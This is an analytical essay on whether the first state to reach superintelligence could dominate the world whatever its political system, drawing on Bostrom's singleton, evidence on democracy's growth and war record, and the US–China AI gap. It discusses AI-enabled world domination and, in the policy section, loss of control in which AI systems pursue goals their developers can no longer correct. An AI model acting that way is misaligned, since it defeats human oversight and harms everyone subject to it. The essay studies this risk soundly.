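# Could the first state to build superintelligence dominate the world, whatever its political system?

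## The argument and the terms it uses

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet, but since the 1980s a small number of writers have argued that the first state to build such a technology could pull so far ahead of every other state that it would become the only top-level authority on Earth. According to this argument, the winner would not need a good political system. Even a dictatorship that wastes capital and punishes people who report bad news could dominate the world if it built superintelligence first. In debates about the rivalry between the United States and China, the argument usually comes with the advice that the West (the United States and its democratic allies) should build superintelligence first.

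Suppose two rival states, A and B, are similar in size and wealth. A has real elections, independent courts and newspapers that report when a ministry wastes money. B has a ruling party that no one can vote out, and its officials tell the leadership what it wants to hear. Suppose also that A's political system is better in that, over fifty years, A would grow richer than B, fix more of its mistakes and keep the support of more of its citizens. But B's best AI laboratory is six months ahead of A's.

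With most technologies, a six-month lead would hardly matter. A would license, copy or reinvent the technology, and its better institutions would still have fifty years to make a difference. Superintelligence may be different, on this argument, because B could use the six months to get from very good AI to superintelligence, and then to weapons and factories that A cannot match. A's better institutions would then never have enough time to help it catch up.

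The advantage of a six-month lead depends on how fast the technology improves. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a measure of AI capability doubles every two years. A state six months ahead then has systems that score about 19% higher than its rival's, since 2^0.25 is roughly 1.19. If the measure doubles every month instead, the leading state's systems score 64 times as high.

### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive tasks about as well as capable humans. Definitions differ on how capable those humans are. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) sets the level at roughly that of the median human. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, calls the term "frustratingly nebulous" and proposes the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured with the cognitive tests psychologists give to people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization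 via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects such definitions because it holds that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way and that a definition is inadequate if nobody can measure whether a system meets it. Two states could therefore each claim to have reached AGI first and each be right by its own test. This ambiguity matters less for the question of world domination, because the argument depends mostly on what comes after AGI.

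The next stage is superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard definition, which *AI as IA* (2025) quotes: an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This leaves open how the intellect works and whether it is conscious. Bostrom also allowed for superintelligence in a single domain, and chess programs would seem to qualify, but the argument needs the broad kind, a system that beats people at scientific research, engineering and strategy. There is no sharp line where superintelligence begins. *From AGI to ASI* places it on a continuum that runs up to a theoretical limit, an idealised agent with the highest possible score on a mathematical measure of general intelligence. So "first to superintelligence" has to mean something like first to reach *enough* of it, and how much is enough depends on the later steps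 of the argument.

The word also has a second meaning. In September 2026 Donald Trump told the United Nations that all artificial intelligence should be called "Super Intelligence". The Jakarta Post's *Super Intelligence, anarchy, and the next Cold War* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry said it "respects" the change but gave no sign of adopting it. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* distinguishes the two senses when it reports a post by the head of AI at Meta, who wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and meant the word in its original sense. A government document with "Super Intelligence" in its title may be about ordinary AI, such as chatbots.

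An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems speed up AI research, so that each generation produces the next one faster. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, pimpale traces the idea to the statistician I. J. Good. Good argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any human would be better than humans at designing machines, including machines cleverer than itself, and that this cycle could continue until machines far surpassed people. The science fiction author Vernor Vinge popularised the idea in the 1990s, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety, later argued that the process might take days or even hours. An intelligence explosion is one process by which AI might reach superintelligence, which is a level of ability. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) leaves open the possibility that superintelligence might instead develop slowly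 enough for states and societies to adapt.

First-mover advantage is the temporary lead of the state or developer that reaches a capability first. The term does not specify how long the lead lasts or what it is good for, but the prospect of it can still drive behaviour. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that each choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing, and sorts the possible outcomes into four "worlds". In the world called Preemption, both states race because each fears the other's first-mover advantage more than catastrophe, even though both may accept that a mutual race will probably end in ruin.

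A decisive strategic advantage is a position of superiority sufficient for complete world domination. Bostrom introduced the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that whether an agent has one depends on its situation, so a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Whether B's systems give it a decisive strategic advantage therefore depends on A's armed forces as much as on B's computers.

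Bostrom separates having a decisive strategic advantage from being willing to use it. For pimpale, an actor has one only if it has both the ability and the "plausible political will" to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own, while it continues developing. The example is a bioweapon that would kill 99% of humanity and spare a chosen few. A terrorist group might find that acceptable, but a democratic nation would not. This definition has some merit, since a state's neighbours would not worry much about a weapon it would never fire. But it also means that two states with identical machines can differ in whether they have a decisive strategic advantage, purely because of their politics. Bostrom's definition is better for analysing the argument because it keeps the machine and the politics separate, which makes it easier to see where politics matters.

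Stopping rivals' technology might also take far less force than conquering them. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", in which the winner uses its advantage to shut down all other AI programmes by force. Yudkowsky calls such a unilateral move a "pivotal act" when it uses an aligned AI to halt every competing project. A state that managed this would not need to station soldiers abroad, and its rivals would keep their own governments but fall further behind every year.

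### The singleton

The last term, "singleton", is Bostrom's (2005) name for the end state, a world in which a single agency makes the decisions at the highest level. *What is a Singleton?* takes the word from set theory, where it means a set with one member. The agency's powers would include preventing any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and controlling the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

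Under that definition, a singleton can have any form of government. Bostrom wrote that it could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine. It could contain a huge variety of people and groups with quite different goals, as a liberal democracy does now. It need not be a government at all, since Bostrom would also count a set of fundamental values that all advanced cultures came to accept, or a single moral code that spread and enforced itself. All of these share the ability to solve global coordination problems, such as arms races that no party wants but none can leave.

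Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton, and he thought it "more likely true than not". His main evidence was a long historical trend towards larger units, from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies. He also expected better surveillance, lie detection and AI to make a singleton easier to build, though he thought cryptography might make some kinds of singleton harder to build.

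The hypothesis is much weaker than the argument about the first state. It sets no date for a singleton, and it allows for one that forms by consent, perhaps after a war so terrible that states agree to pool their authority. Someone could accept the hypothesis and still think it absurd that a six-month lead in AI would produce a singleton.

But the same note contains an early form of the stronger claim. Bostrom wrote that a singleton is a plausible outcome of many scenarios in which one agency gets a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule). The leader could use its superiority to keep others from catching up, especially in the technologies its security depends on. Bostrom did not recommend this. He hoped a good singleton could prevent several dangers, including a single state, elite group or individual getting superintelligence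 first and using it to harm everybody else or grab enormous resources. He also pointed out that competition between states limits the damage a bad state can do, and that a bad singleton would face no such limit.

Bostrom supports the claim about a decisive lead by citing the engineer K. Eric Drexler, whose *Engines of Creation* (1986) introduced a wide public to nanotechnology. Drexler imagined "assemblers", molecular machines that could build almost anything, including more assemblers. Machines that copy themselves multiply exponentially until they run short of energy or materials, so a state could go from one working prototype to a vast arsenal very quickly. AI would also speed up the development of the prototype, because automated engineering systems could design new weapons far faster than human teams. Drexler concluded that a state that made the breakthrough first could rapidly build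 a decisive military force.

His second worry was more directly about political systems. Rulers have always needed people as workers and soldiers, which has given even bad rulers some reason to keep their subjects alive and more or less cooperative. A state with self-copying machines and capable AI could do without human workers and soldiers. Country B's failure to keep its citizens' cooperation would then weaken it much less than it would weaken a state that depends on their labour.

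Much of the current discussion keeps the structure of the argument but replaces assemblers with AI as the breakthrough. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* uses terms from international relations to describe how a state with a decisive advantage could take the world "from anarchy to hierarchy". In that field, anarchy means the absence of any authority above states, not disorder.

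### Two meanings of "inferior"

A political system is the way a state chooses, constrains and replaces its rulers. The claim that an inferior political system could win can mislead, because "inferior" has two meanings. A system can be inferior in performance, which means that over time it does worse at growth, at correcting errors and at keeping the consent of the governed. It can also be morally inferior, for example because it imprisons dissidents or denies people a vote. The two often go together, but a brutal government might run an efficient economy for decades, and a humane one might stagnate.

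The argument about domination uses "inferior" in the performance sense. The claim that liberal democracies have nothing to fear because free societies win in the end is also about performance, and the reply is that B may already dominate the world by then. People dread B's victory because of what B would do with the world, which is a concern about moral inferiority.

The performance sense of "inferior" also has a problem. If B builds superintelligence before A, a defender of B could say that B's system performed better in the only contest that counted, and so was never inferior. The claim that a state with an inferior system could win the race would then be false by definition, and uninformative. Judging performance by each system's general record over time, excluding the race itself, avoids this problem.

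### The premises

With the terms in place, the argument looks like this:

1. One state reaches superintelligence before any other.
2. Its lead widens, or at least lasts long enough to be useful.
3. It turns the lead into overwhelming economic or military power.
4. Its rivals cannot stop it.
5. It uses the power to put itself above all other states, and it keeps that position.
6. None of these steps requires a good political system.

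These premises imply that the first state to build superintelligence could become a singleton even if its political system is worse than its rivals'.

If premise 1 is true, a state has a first-mover advantage and nothing more. An intelligence explosion is the usual reason for believing premise 2. If premises 3 and 4 both hold, the state has a decisive strategic advantage, and if premise 5 holds too, that advantage leads to a singleton.

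The argument depends on all of premises 1 to 5, so it fails if any one of them is false. If each premise had a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be about 59%. At 80% each, it would be about 33%. These percentages are illustrative, not estimates. The conclusion says only that domination "could" happen, which requires only that the premises might all be true, and even a small chance of permanent world domination deserves some attention. Justifying a national policy with the argument would require showing more than that domination is possible.

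Unlike the earlier premises, premise 6 does not add another event to the sequence. It can be true even if political systems make some difference. For example, B's habit of hiding bad news might slow its laboratories and waste a third of its chips, but premise 6 could still hold if B could complete each step despite this handicap. The premise would be false if a state like B could not take one of the steps at all, or could take it only so slowly that A always arrived first.

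The premises all simplify by treating states as the builders of superintelligence, although companies build frontier AI. The Jakarta Post contrasts this with the hydrogen bomb. Counting a company's lead as its country's assumes that the government could take control of the technology when it mattered.

### The step to policy

If premises 1 to 6 are all true, they imply that somebody might come to dominate the world and that good institutions would not prevent it. They do not imply that "the West must be first." The case for a policy of racing also needs several more premises, mostly of a different type.

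The most obvious assumption behind the case for racing is that domination by a Western state would be morally better than domination by its rival, by enough to justify the risks of the contest. That in turn assumes that the Western state would still be a liberal democracy after it had won, and that its government would control the superintelligence. The second assumption fails if there is a loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals that their developers and governments can no longer correct. Racing would also have to improve the West's chances of being first without making war or loss of control much more likely. Finally, there must be no better option, such as an agreement under which nobody builds superintelligence for now.

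Some people accept such premises. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, on the hope that democracies might turn superiority in AI into a "durable advantage". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* takes the opposite view of a race, partly because at most one party can win and nothing guarantees that it would be the United States. That reason doesn't depend on any theory of AI.

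## How rivalry has punished weak political systems, and why a singleton would end it

The argument about the first state contradicts a common reading of modern history, in which better political systems win in the long run. By the early 1990s, liberal democracies had outcompeted most of the powerful monarchies, fascist dictatorships and communist states. If that pattern holds, the badly governed state B should end up behind A, whatever B invents first.

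The American political scientist Francis Fukuyama made the best-known case for this reading in *The End of History and the Last Man* (1992). He argued that history has a direction and will eventually lead most of humanity to liberal democracy. Half of his theory rests on modern science, which he chose because almost everyone agrees that scientific knowledge accumulates.

Science gives a military advantage to the states that have it. As long as war remains possible, a state that wants to stay independent has to keep up with its neighbours, which Fukuyama calls "defensive modernisation". As well as buying weapons, the state has to build a central administration, educate its whole population, and organise work by function and efficiency instead of by tribe, sect and family. Fukuyama thought that science also pushes states towards capitalism. Central planning got the socialist countries to roughly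 the industrial level of 1950s Europe, but it coped badly with economies that depend on information and innovation.

To test how strong this pressure is, Fukuyama imagined a war that destroys the advanced countries and leaves the survivors disgusted with military technology. He expected them to return to it anyway. Some states would treat the disaster as an opportunity, and the better-behaved ones would have to copy them to survive, which is an odd result for a theory that people find reassuring.

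The mechanism also doesn't produce democracy by itself. Fukuyama saw "no economically necessary reason" why advanced industry should produce political liberty, and he pointed to Bismarck's Germany, Meiji Japan and Singapore as technologically advanced capitalist states under authoritarian rule. He granted that authoritarian states can often grow faster than democracies can. To explain the step from capitalism to democracy, he relied on the other half of his theory, Hegel's idea that people want others to recognise their worth. He argued that once people are educated and reasonably comfortable, they want a government that treats them as adults.

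So in the half of the theory that depends on rivalry, rivals punish technological backwardness, and they punish bad government only where it causes backwardness. That half is a poor reply to the argument about superintelligence, because B has the better technology and the pressure to keep up falls on A.

### The evidence on growth

Economists have disagreed for decades about whether democracy makes countries richer. A 2005 review of the research concluded that democracy's net effect on growth was "negative or null". In *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019) challenged that view with data on 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. They counted a country as democratic only when several sources agreed, which gave them 122 transitions to democracy and 71 reversals.

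The main difficulty is that GDP tends to dip just before a country becomes democratic. As Acemoglu explained to MIT News, dictatorships collapse when they have economic problems, so a new democracy spends its first years climbing out of somebody else's recession. A simple comparison makes it look as though democracy does nothing. To deal with this, the economists estimated an equation that includes each country's recent GDP:

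y(c,t) = β·D(c,t) + γ₁·y(c,t−1) + … + γ₄·y(c,t−4) + α(c) + δ(t) + ε(c,t)

Here y is the logarithm of GDP per head in country c and year t, and D is 1 for a democracy and 0 otherwise. The four earlier values of y capture the dip. The term α absorbs a country's fixed traits, such as its geography, δ absorbs shocks that hit every country in the same year, and ε is what remains.

In the preferred version of the equation, democracy raises GDP per head by about 0.79% (β) in the year of the transition. But each year's GDP depends on GDP in earlier years, so the effect builds up. The γ terms add up to about 0.963, which makes the long-run effect 0.79 / (1 − 0.963), or about 21%. After 25 years the effect is 16.9%, with a standard error of 5.3 percentage points. Other versions give 25-year effects from 8.5% to 29.5%.

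All of this assumes that, among countries with similar recent GDP, the ones that became democracies were not already heading for faster growth. Acemoglu and colleagues call this assumption strong but not implausible. They checked it using democracy's tendency to spread in regional waves, because a wave that starts in neighbouring countries has less to do with a country's own economic prospects. This method gave an effect of about 25% after 25 years.

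The result is probably the best evidence that democracy is the better system in the performance sense, but the effect is modest. Marginal Revolution's *Is Democracy Doomed?* (2019), a sceptical post on an economics blog, compares it with the raw gap in the same data, where democracies averaged $8,149 per head and nondemocracies $2,074. A 20% gain on the lower figure is about $415, or roughly 7% of the gap. Most of the difference between rich democracies and poor dictatorships must have come from something else.

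The gain is also slow. Acemoglu told MIT News that new democracies are not noticeably richer after five or six years, are a little richer after ten to fifteen, and reach the 20% figure only after about 25. Democracies in the sample seem to have invested more and provided better schooling and health care, which likely explains the gain, though the evidence for these causes is weaker than for the main result. Such changes would take time to raise incomes, since a child who starts school the year after a transition will not start work for another decade or more.

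### The evidence on war

War can punish a weak state much faster than slow growth can. *Democracies at War* (Reiter and Stam, 2002) found that democracies had won more than three quarters of the wars they had taken part in since 1815. It attributed this record to elections and soldiers, and rejected some obvious explanations, including that democracies are richer and that they come to each other's rescue.

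Elected leaders who lose a war are likely to lose office, so they mostly start wars that they expect to win. An autocrat can use repression to survive a defeat, and so can take more risks. Reiter (2010), in *A Closer Look at Case Studies on Democracy, Selection Effects, and Victory*, added that democracies choose their wars better because open debate exposes bad plans and generals promoted on merit can warn the leader, without fear of punishment, that a war will go badly. Democratic soldiers are also said to take more initiative because their culture values the individual. That benefit may be short-lived, since Reiter and Stam (1998), in *Democracy and Battlefield Military Effectiveness*, found that the advantages of democratic armies dwindle as a war drags on.

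The statistics are disputed. Downes (2009), in *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?*, reanalysed the data with draws included as a possible outcome. Democracies' advantage was then no longer statistically significant, whether they started the war or were attacked. He also looked closely at Vietnam, one of the omitted draws, where voters helped push a democratic leader into the kind of hopeless war they are supposed to keep him out of. Lyndon Johnson's senior officials knew that escalation was likely to bring a long and costly stalemate, but Johnson escalated anyway, partly because he thought that pulling out would wreck his domestic programme.

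Reiter replied that Vietnam was perhaps an exception, and Downes had said he did not claim such cases were common. Reiter also cited many other studies that support the theory, and he and Stam published a separate reply to Downes's statistics. They may be right about the average war. But a result that depends on how the analyst treats draws gives little reason for confidence about a contest that would happen only once.

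Even if Reiter and Stam are completely right, A can take little comfort from their theory. Democracies win partly because they stay out of wars they would lose, and A could not stay out if B attacked it or issued an ultimatum. Soldiers with initiative would also matter less if B's weapons made soldiers unnecessary.

The historian Azar Gat doubted that the great wars of the twentieth century showed much about political systems. In his *Foreign Affairs* essay *The Return of Authoritarian Great Powers*, Gat (2007) separated the capitalist dictatorships from the communist ones. He thought the communist economies failed because of how they worked, but that Germany and Japan lost because they were medium-sized countries fighting a much bigger coalition, which in the Second World War included the Soviet Union.

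The United States accounted for much of that coalition's size, since throughout the century it had more power than the next two strongest states combined. Gat granted that liberal government helped the United States grow and attract immigrants, but he thought the country also needed an enormous, fertile and thinly populated continent. Canada, Australia and New Zealand had similar institutions but never became superpowers. He wrote that without the United States, liberal democracy might well have lost.

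Gat's view conflicts with Reiter and Stam's on two points. He thought material power decided the world wars, and he reported that most people who have judged the matter rate the fascist armies as the better fighters. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Reiter and Stam describe a statistical average over many wars, while Gat describes a few very large ones. The very large wars are more relevant to world domination, but there are too few of them to establish a rule in either direction, and we can't test how the Second World War would have gone without the United States.

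Gat also worried about peacetime evidence because the most powerful country after 1945 was a liberal democracy, and smaller capitalist countries had no other successful model to copy and no other great power to turn to. The sample that Acemoglu and colleagues later used comes entirely from that period. If some of the benefits of becoming a democracy came from joining the winning side, the same transition might bring smaller gains if the strongest state were a dictatorship.

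China makes Gat's point about size more pressing. *The Authoritarian Challenge*, a *Journal of Democracy* review of his later book, describes China as "certainly not 'too small'". If Gat is right that the last capitalist authoritarian powers lost because they were too small, the West cannot count on its next authoritarian rival having the same weakness.

### What a singleton would remove

Despite these doubts, rivalry between states puts some limit on how badly a government can perform. Bostrom lists five ways a world of many states corrects one that stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system. Other states may overtake it, they may invade or intervene, some of its people may leave, inventions made elsewhere may gradually reach it, and its people may look at more successful societies and decide to reform their own or to revolt. He says none of these would operate in a bad singleton.

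Being overtaken matters because a state can lose territory, influence or the ability to defend itself. The communist economies' failure to catch up was a serious problem for the Soviet Union only because the United States existed. A singleton could waste a third of everything it produced and still have no competitor to fall behind. "Inferior performance" would also be hard to measure, since there would be no other system to compare it with at the time.

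Foreign intervention requires another state with an army strong enough to intervene. Foreign armies ended Nazi rule in Germany, and there is little reason to think that Germans would have ended it in 1945 without them. A singleton has no other states outside it, and by definition nobody inside it can threaten its supremacy either.

Emigration helps the people who leave, but it also disciplines their government, which loses workers and taxpayers. East Germany built the Berlin Wall largely to stop such losses. Once one authority controls all territory, people cannot escape its rule by moving, so emigration no longer disciplines it.

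Imported technology has rescued many backward states. The standard example is Meiji Japan, which modernised by learning from stronger countries. B would start out well ahead in technology, so it might not need foreign inventions for a long time. But if its officials later suppressed a promising line of research, perhaps because the results were embarrassing, no foreign laboratory would continue the work and show them what they had missed.

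The last process is the example of other societies, which may have done the most to punish weak political systems, though it is the least dramatic. Fukuyama describes how Burma tried to cut itself off from economic development after the Second World War, and how hard this became as nearby Singapore and Thailand boomed. Reiter and Stam give a similar account of Eastern Europe, where better communications made it harder for communist governments to hide Western prosperity. People living under a singleton could compare it only with the past, as their government taught it, or with imaginary societies in books.

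This list applies most fully to a tightly run singleton. A looser one might forbid its subjects to build advanced AI but otherwise let them keep their own governments, so some emigration and comparison would still be possible. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies for this reason. A bad one could do the same but would have less motive to, because its people would keep seeing from those societies that life could be better.

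Even without rivals, a singleton could face pressure from its own people. If Fukuyama is right that educated people come to demand recognition, they would presumably keep demanding it under a world government. How long a singleton could last depends partly on whether this demand could bring down a state with superintelligent police.

### Slow advantages against a fast lead

The corrective processes also take time, and they have to finish before a singleton forms. Stalin's Soviet Union went from a peasant society to an industrial power between 1928 and the late 1930s, and for a while many people took this as proof that planning under a police state worked better than free markets. Gat notes that the Soviet system also excelled at mass production in the Second World War and kept up militarily during the Cold War. The state did eventually suffer for its economic system, but it lasted until 1991.

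Suppose A and B start with economies of equal size, and better institutions let A's grow about one percentage point a year faster. A's economy would then be about 2% larger than B's after two years, 10% larger after ten and 64% larger after fifty. One point a year is a high assumption, since a gain of 20% over 25 years is only about 0.7% a year. The effect that Acemoglu and colleagues estimated in their preferred version also levels off at about 21%, so it would never reach 64%.

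The same arithmetic shows how long A would need to make up for a sudden jump by B, if B then grew at its old rate.

| Size of B's one-off lead | Years for A to catch up at 1% a year |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 10 |
| 2 times | about 70 |
| 10 times | about 231 |
| 64 times | about 418 |

The last row uses an invented example of a six-month lead when capability doubles every month. It shows that this slow kind of advantage is poorly suited to closing a gap of that size. It doesn't forecast how far ahead B would be economically or militarily, because a score for AI capability doesn't measure either.

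A twofold lead for B would hurt A but probably not make B a singleton. According to Gat, the United States had about that large a lead over each of its nearest rivals for a hundred years, and the world still contained many independent states. A decisive lead would have to be much larger, or of a different type, such as a weapon that makes the other side's weapons useless. If B could gain such a lead in a year or two, A's extra 2% of growth would not matter.

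But good institutions can also help in ways other than growth. The information advantage that Reiter describes could help within weeks, if A's officials told their president that a laboratory's safety tests had failed and B's officials kept quiet. Bad institutions can also do damage quickly. Gat describes how German war production lagged between 1940 and 1942, when Germany had a real chance of conquering the Soviet Union. Historians still argue about why, but one cause was that Hitler set rival officials against one another and party bosses guarded their own domains. The lag in production may have lost Germany the war. So political systems could still matter in a short race, despite the arithmetic of growth.

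A's growth before the race also matters. If A had already grown one percentage point a year faster than B for fifty years, it would enter the race 64% richer, with more to spend on chips and laboratories, and probably with some of B's best scientists. This advantage would have built up slowly, but A could use it from the first day. The timing argument counts against A only after B has pulled ahead, and A's institutions may have made that less likely.

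## Which state could be first, and whether its political system affects that

In the example of countries A and B, the badly governed state had a six-month lead. The real gap is about that size, but a democracy is ahead. The Epoch Capabilities Index, produced by the research institute Epoch AI, combines AI models' results on many tests into a single score. Since 2023, every model at the top of the index has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. China is the only non-Western country near the front, so for now, whether a non-Western state could be first depends on whether China could.

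### How many months behind

The seven-month average covers models released up to December 2025. Epoch AI's later scores run to May 2026. The highest Chinese score among them is 151.6, for Kimi K2.6, which the Beijing company Moonshot released in April 2026. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4.

scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* describes three ways to convert that gap of nearly eight points into months. An analyst can count back to an American model that scored slightly higher than the Chinese one, which makes the lag look too short, or to one that scored slightly lower, which makes it look too long. The third way is to fit a smooth line through each country's scores and compare the lines.

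Kimi K2.6's lag is five months if counted from Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025) and a little over eight if counted from GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025). A crude substitute for the fitted lines is to divide the gap by the speed of the frontier, which Epoch AI puts at 14 points a year since September 2024. This gives a lag of between six and seven months. Epoch's uncertainty ranges for the two models overlap, so none of these figures is accurate to the month, but they fit the earlier average and don't suggest that the gap was closing.

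Comparisons of open and closed models often produce lower figures. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, while a closed model stays on its developer's servers. Epoch found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave four to eight months for the same comparison in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so these figures give some indication of how far behind China is. They don't measure China's lag directly, because OpenAI has also released an open-weight model and Alibaba kept its Qwen3-Max closed.

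The gap can look even smaller as a percentage. Stanford's 2026 AI Index Report put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at only 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). On Epoch's index, GPT-5.5 Pro led Kimi K2.6 by about 5%, equivalent to five to eight months.

The later evidence is less exact. Moonshot's Kimi K3 attracted attention in July 2026, but thezvi, in *AI #178*, an issue of a weekly AI newsletter, judged it consistent with earlier trends. According to Mint, researchers at China's top labs still thought in September that they were months or more behind. OpenAI and Google had both released newer models by the end of November, according to thezvi's *AI #196*.

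All of these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. A company's best unreleased model may be well ahead of its best public one, and nobody outside the companies knows whether that gap is larger in America or in China.

### Chips, electricity, people and money

Chips are probably the main reason for the American lead. Frontier models need huge numbers of advanced processors, and the United States restricts their sale to China. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* translates a panel held in Beijing that January. Lin Junyang, who led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, estimated there that the United States had 10 to 100 times as much computing power as China. Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher now at Tencent, said two main bottlenecks were software and chip production, especially the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon.

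The restrictions have gaps. President Trump approved export licences for certain advanced chips in December 2025, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen*. thezvi complained in *AI #189* that the United States was letting Tencent lease 100,000 chips. If the American lead depends mostly on chips, such sales and leases could reduce it.

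China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, thinks this matters little. She points out that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's power and that China generates less per person than America does. The second point seems weak, since a data centre needs a lot of power in one place, whatever the national average per person. Her better argument is that cheap electricity lets China run inefficient chips but can't replace the advanced chips and memory it lacks. If China overcame that shortage, or if American data centres ran short of power before then, electricity could matter a great deal.

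Qian also reports that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Researchers from China made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States that year. A few famous people have returned to China, including Yao and Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, but Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth of what American labs pay and can offer less computing power for experiments. The Chinese company DeepSeek had about a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic at the end of 2025.

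Caixin Global reports that private AI investment in the United States was $285.9 billion. For comparison, Zhipu (also known as Z.AI), one of China's most ambitious AI companies, raised $5 billion in 2026. The private investment figure excludes Chinese state spending, so it exaggerates the difference between the countries by an unknown amount. Caixin Global also reports that Stanford counted 50 American models and 30 Chinese ones. China leads in research publications and robots.

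### A company's lead and a state's lead

Since companies build frontier AI, a company's lead belongs to its country only if the government can direct the company or take over its system. In the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept defence contracts and to serve them before other customers. Seizing a company is harder. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not take over the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even though the country was fighting in Korea and he feared a strike would stop steel production. It is unclear how far the 1950 act would let a president commandeer an AI model, but Congress could pass a new law.

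So far Washington has mostly encouraged American AI companies. According to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*, an executive order of November 2025 launched the Genesis Mission, a federal science programme, and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. A congressional commission had already recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI. The government owned the atomic bombs that the original project built from the start, whereas the AI companies still own their models and decide what to do with them.

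Chinese companies have much less room to refuse government demands. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to assist state intelligence work, the National Defence Mobilisation Law lets the government requisition civilian property in an emergency, and China's courts answer to the Communist Party. The government can also act quickly. In November 2020, regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, a giant payments company, two days before trading was due to begin.

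OhmyNews' *자기 진화하는 AI, 인류의 위협인가 공공재인가*, a Korean article on self-improving AI, describes a division of labour in which Chinese companies speed up AI development and the state slows it down. American companies have to agree among themselves to slow down, while the Chinese government needs nobody's agreement. This fairly describes who holds power, but the state has not yet pushed companies very hard to slow down. The AI safety framework that Chinese regulators issued in September 2026 is not legally binding, although officials use it as a reference when companies register their products.

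A one-party state therefore has a real advantage at this point. If a lead lasts seven months, a government that takes control of a laboratory in a week still has most of the lead, while one that spends five months in court has two months left. The advantage is smaller if the laboratory's staff resign or work badly under compulsion, and neither government has yet tried to run a frontier lab.

China could also steal a model. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which argues for much tighter security, claims that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. Outsiders cannot easily check this, but if it is true, China could catch up with the United States in a day, at a tiny fraction of the cost of training the model. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) similarly predicted that China had a clear path to competing unless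 American labs drastically improved their security. Theft alone would not put China ahead, since the original owner would still have the model. China would also have to use it faster or have more computing power to run it.

### Whether authoritarian rule helps or hinders

China's "AI Plus" initiative aims for AI to reach 70% penetration across the economy by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to Vedomosti's *Коммунисты и ИИ* (2026). Targets like these encourage every official to back the same industries, and Xi Jinping has complained about the result. An article on elite doubts about AI, which JumpCrisscross shared on a discussion forum, quotes him asking whether every province should really be developing AI, computing power and electric vehicles. The introduction to the economist Zhou Tianyong's *High Tech Is No Substitute for Economic Reform* quotes his broader warning that, without determined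 reform, inefficient state-owned companies will take up more of the economy.

American investors have put $285.9 billion into AI without a central government plan, so markets can evidently raise very large sums for it. Investors might stop if the returns disappoint, though, while a state could keep funding it.

Censorship seems to hinder AI development less than one might expect. Chinese rules require chatbots to repeat the Party's positions, but a model trained not to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre can still write software. Closed platforms may hinder development slightly more. Qian notes that only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, partly because apps such as WeChat block outside crawlers, so Chinese and American labs train on much the same web data, most of it Western.

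Yao thinks China's deeper problem is a shortage of people who will take very risky bets. Once somebody has proved that a method works, Chinese teams can usually reproduce it within months, but they avoid problems that may have no solution. He blames the economy, the business environment and culture, but doesn't mention politics. Whatever the cause, a country with this shortage would be better at staying seven months behind than at taking the lead.

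The best evidence that autocracy can help AI is *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. They matched records of Chinese government contracts with data on AI firms and on local unrest since the early 2010s. After unrest, local governments bought more facial-recognition technology. To test whether this reduced protest, the economists looked at the effect of weather that usually favours protest. It led to fewer protests in places that had already bought a lot of the technology.

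The firms that won these contracts produced more software afterwards, for commercial customers as well as for the police, and were more likely to export. So repression created demand for AI, and meeting that demand made the firms more innovative.

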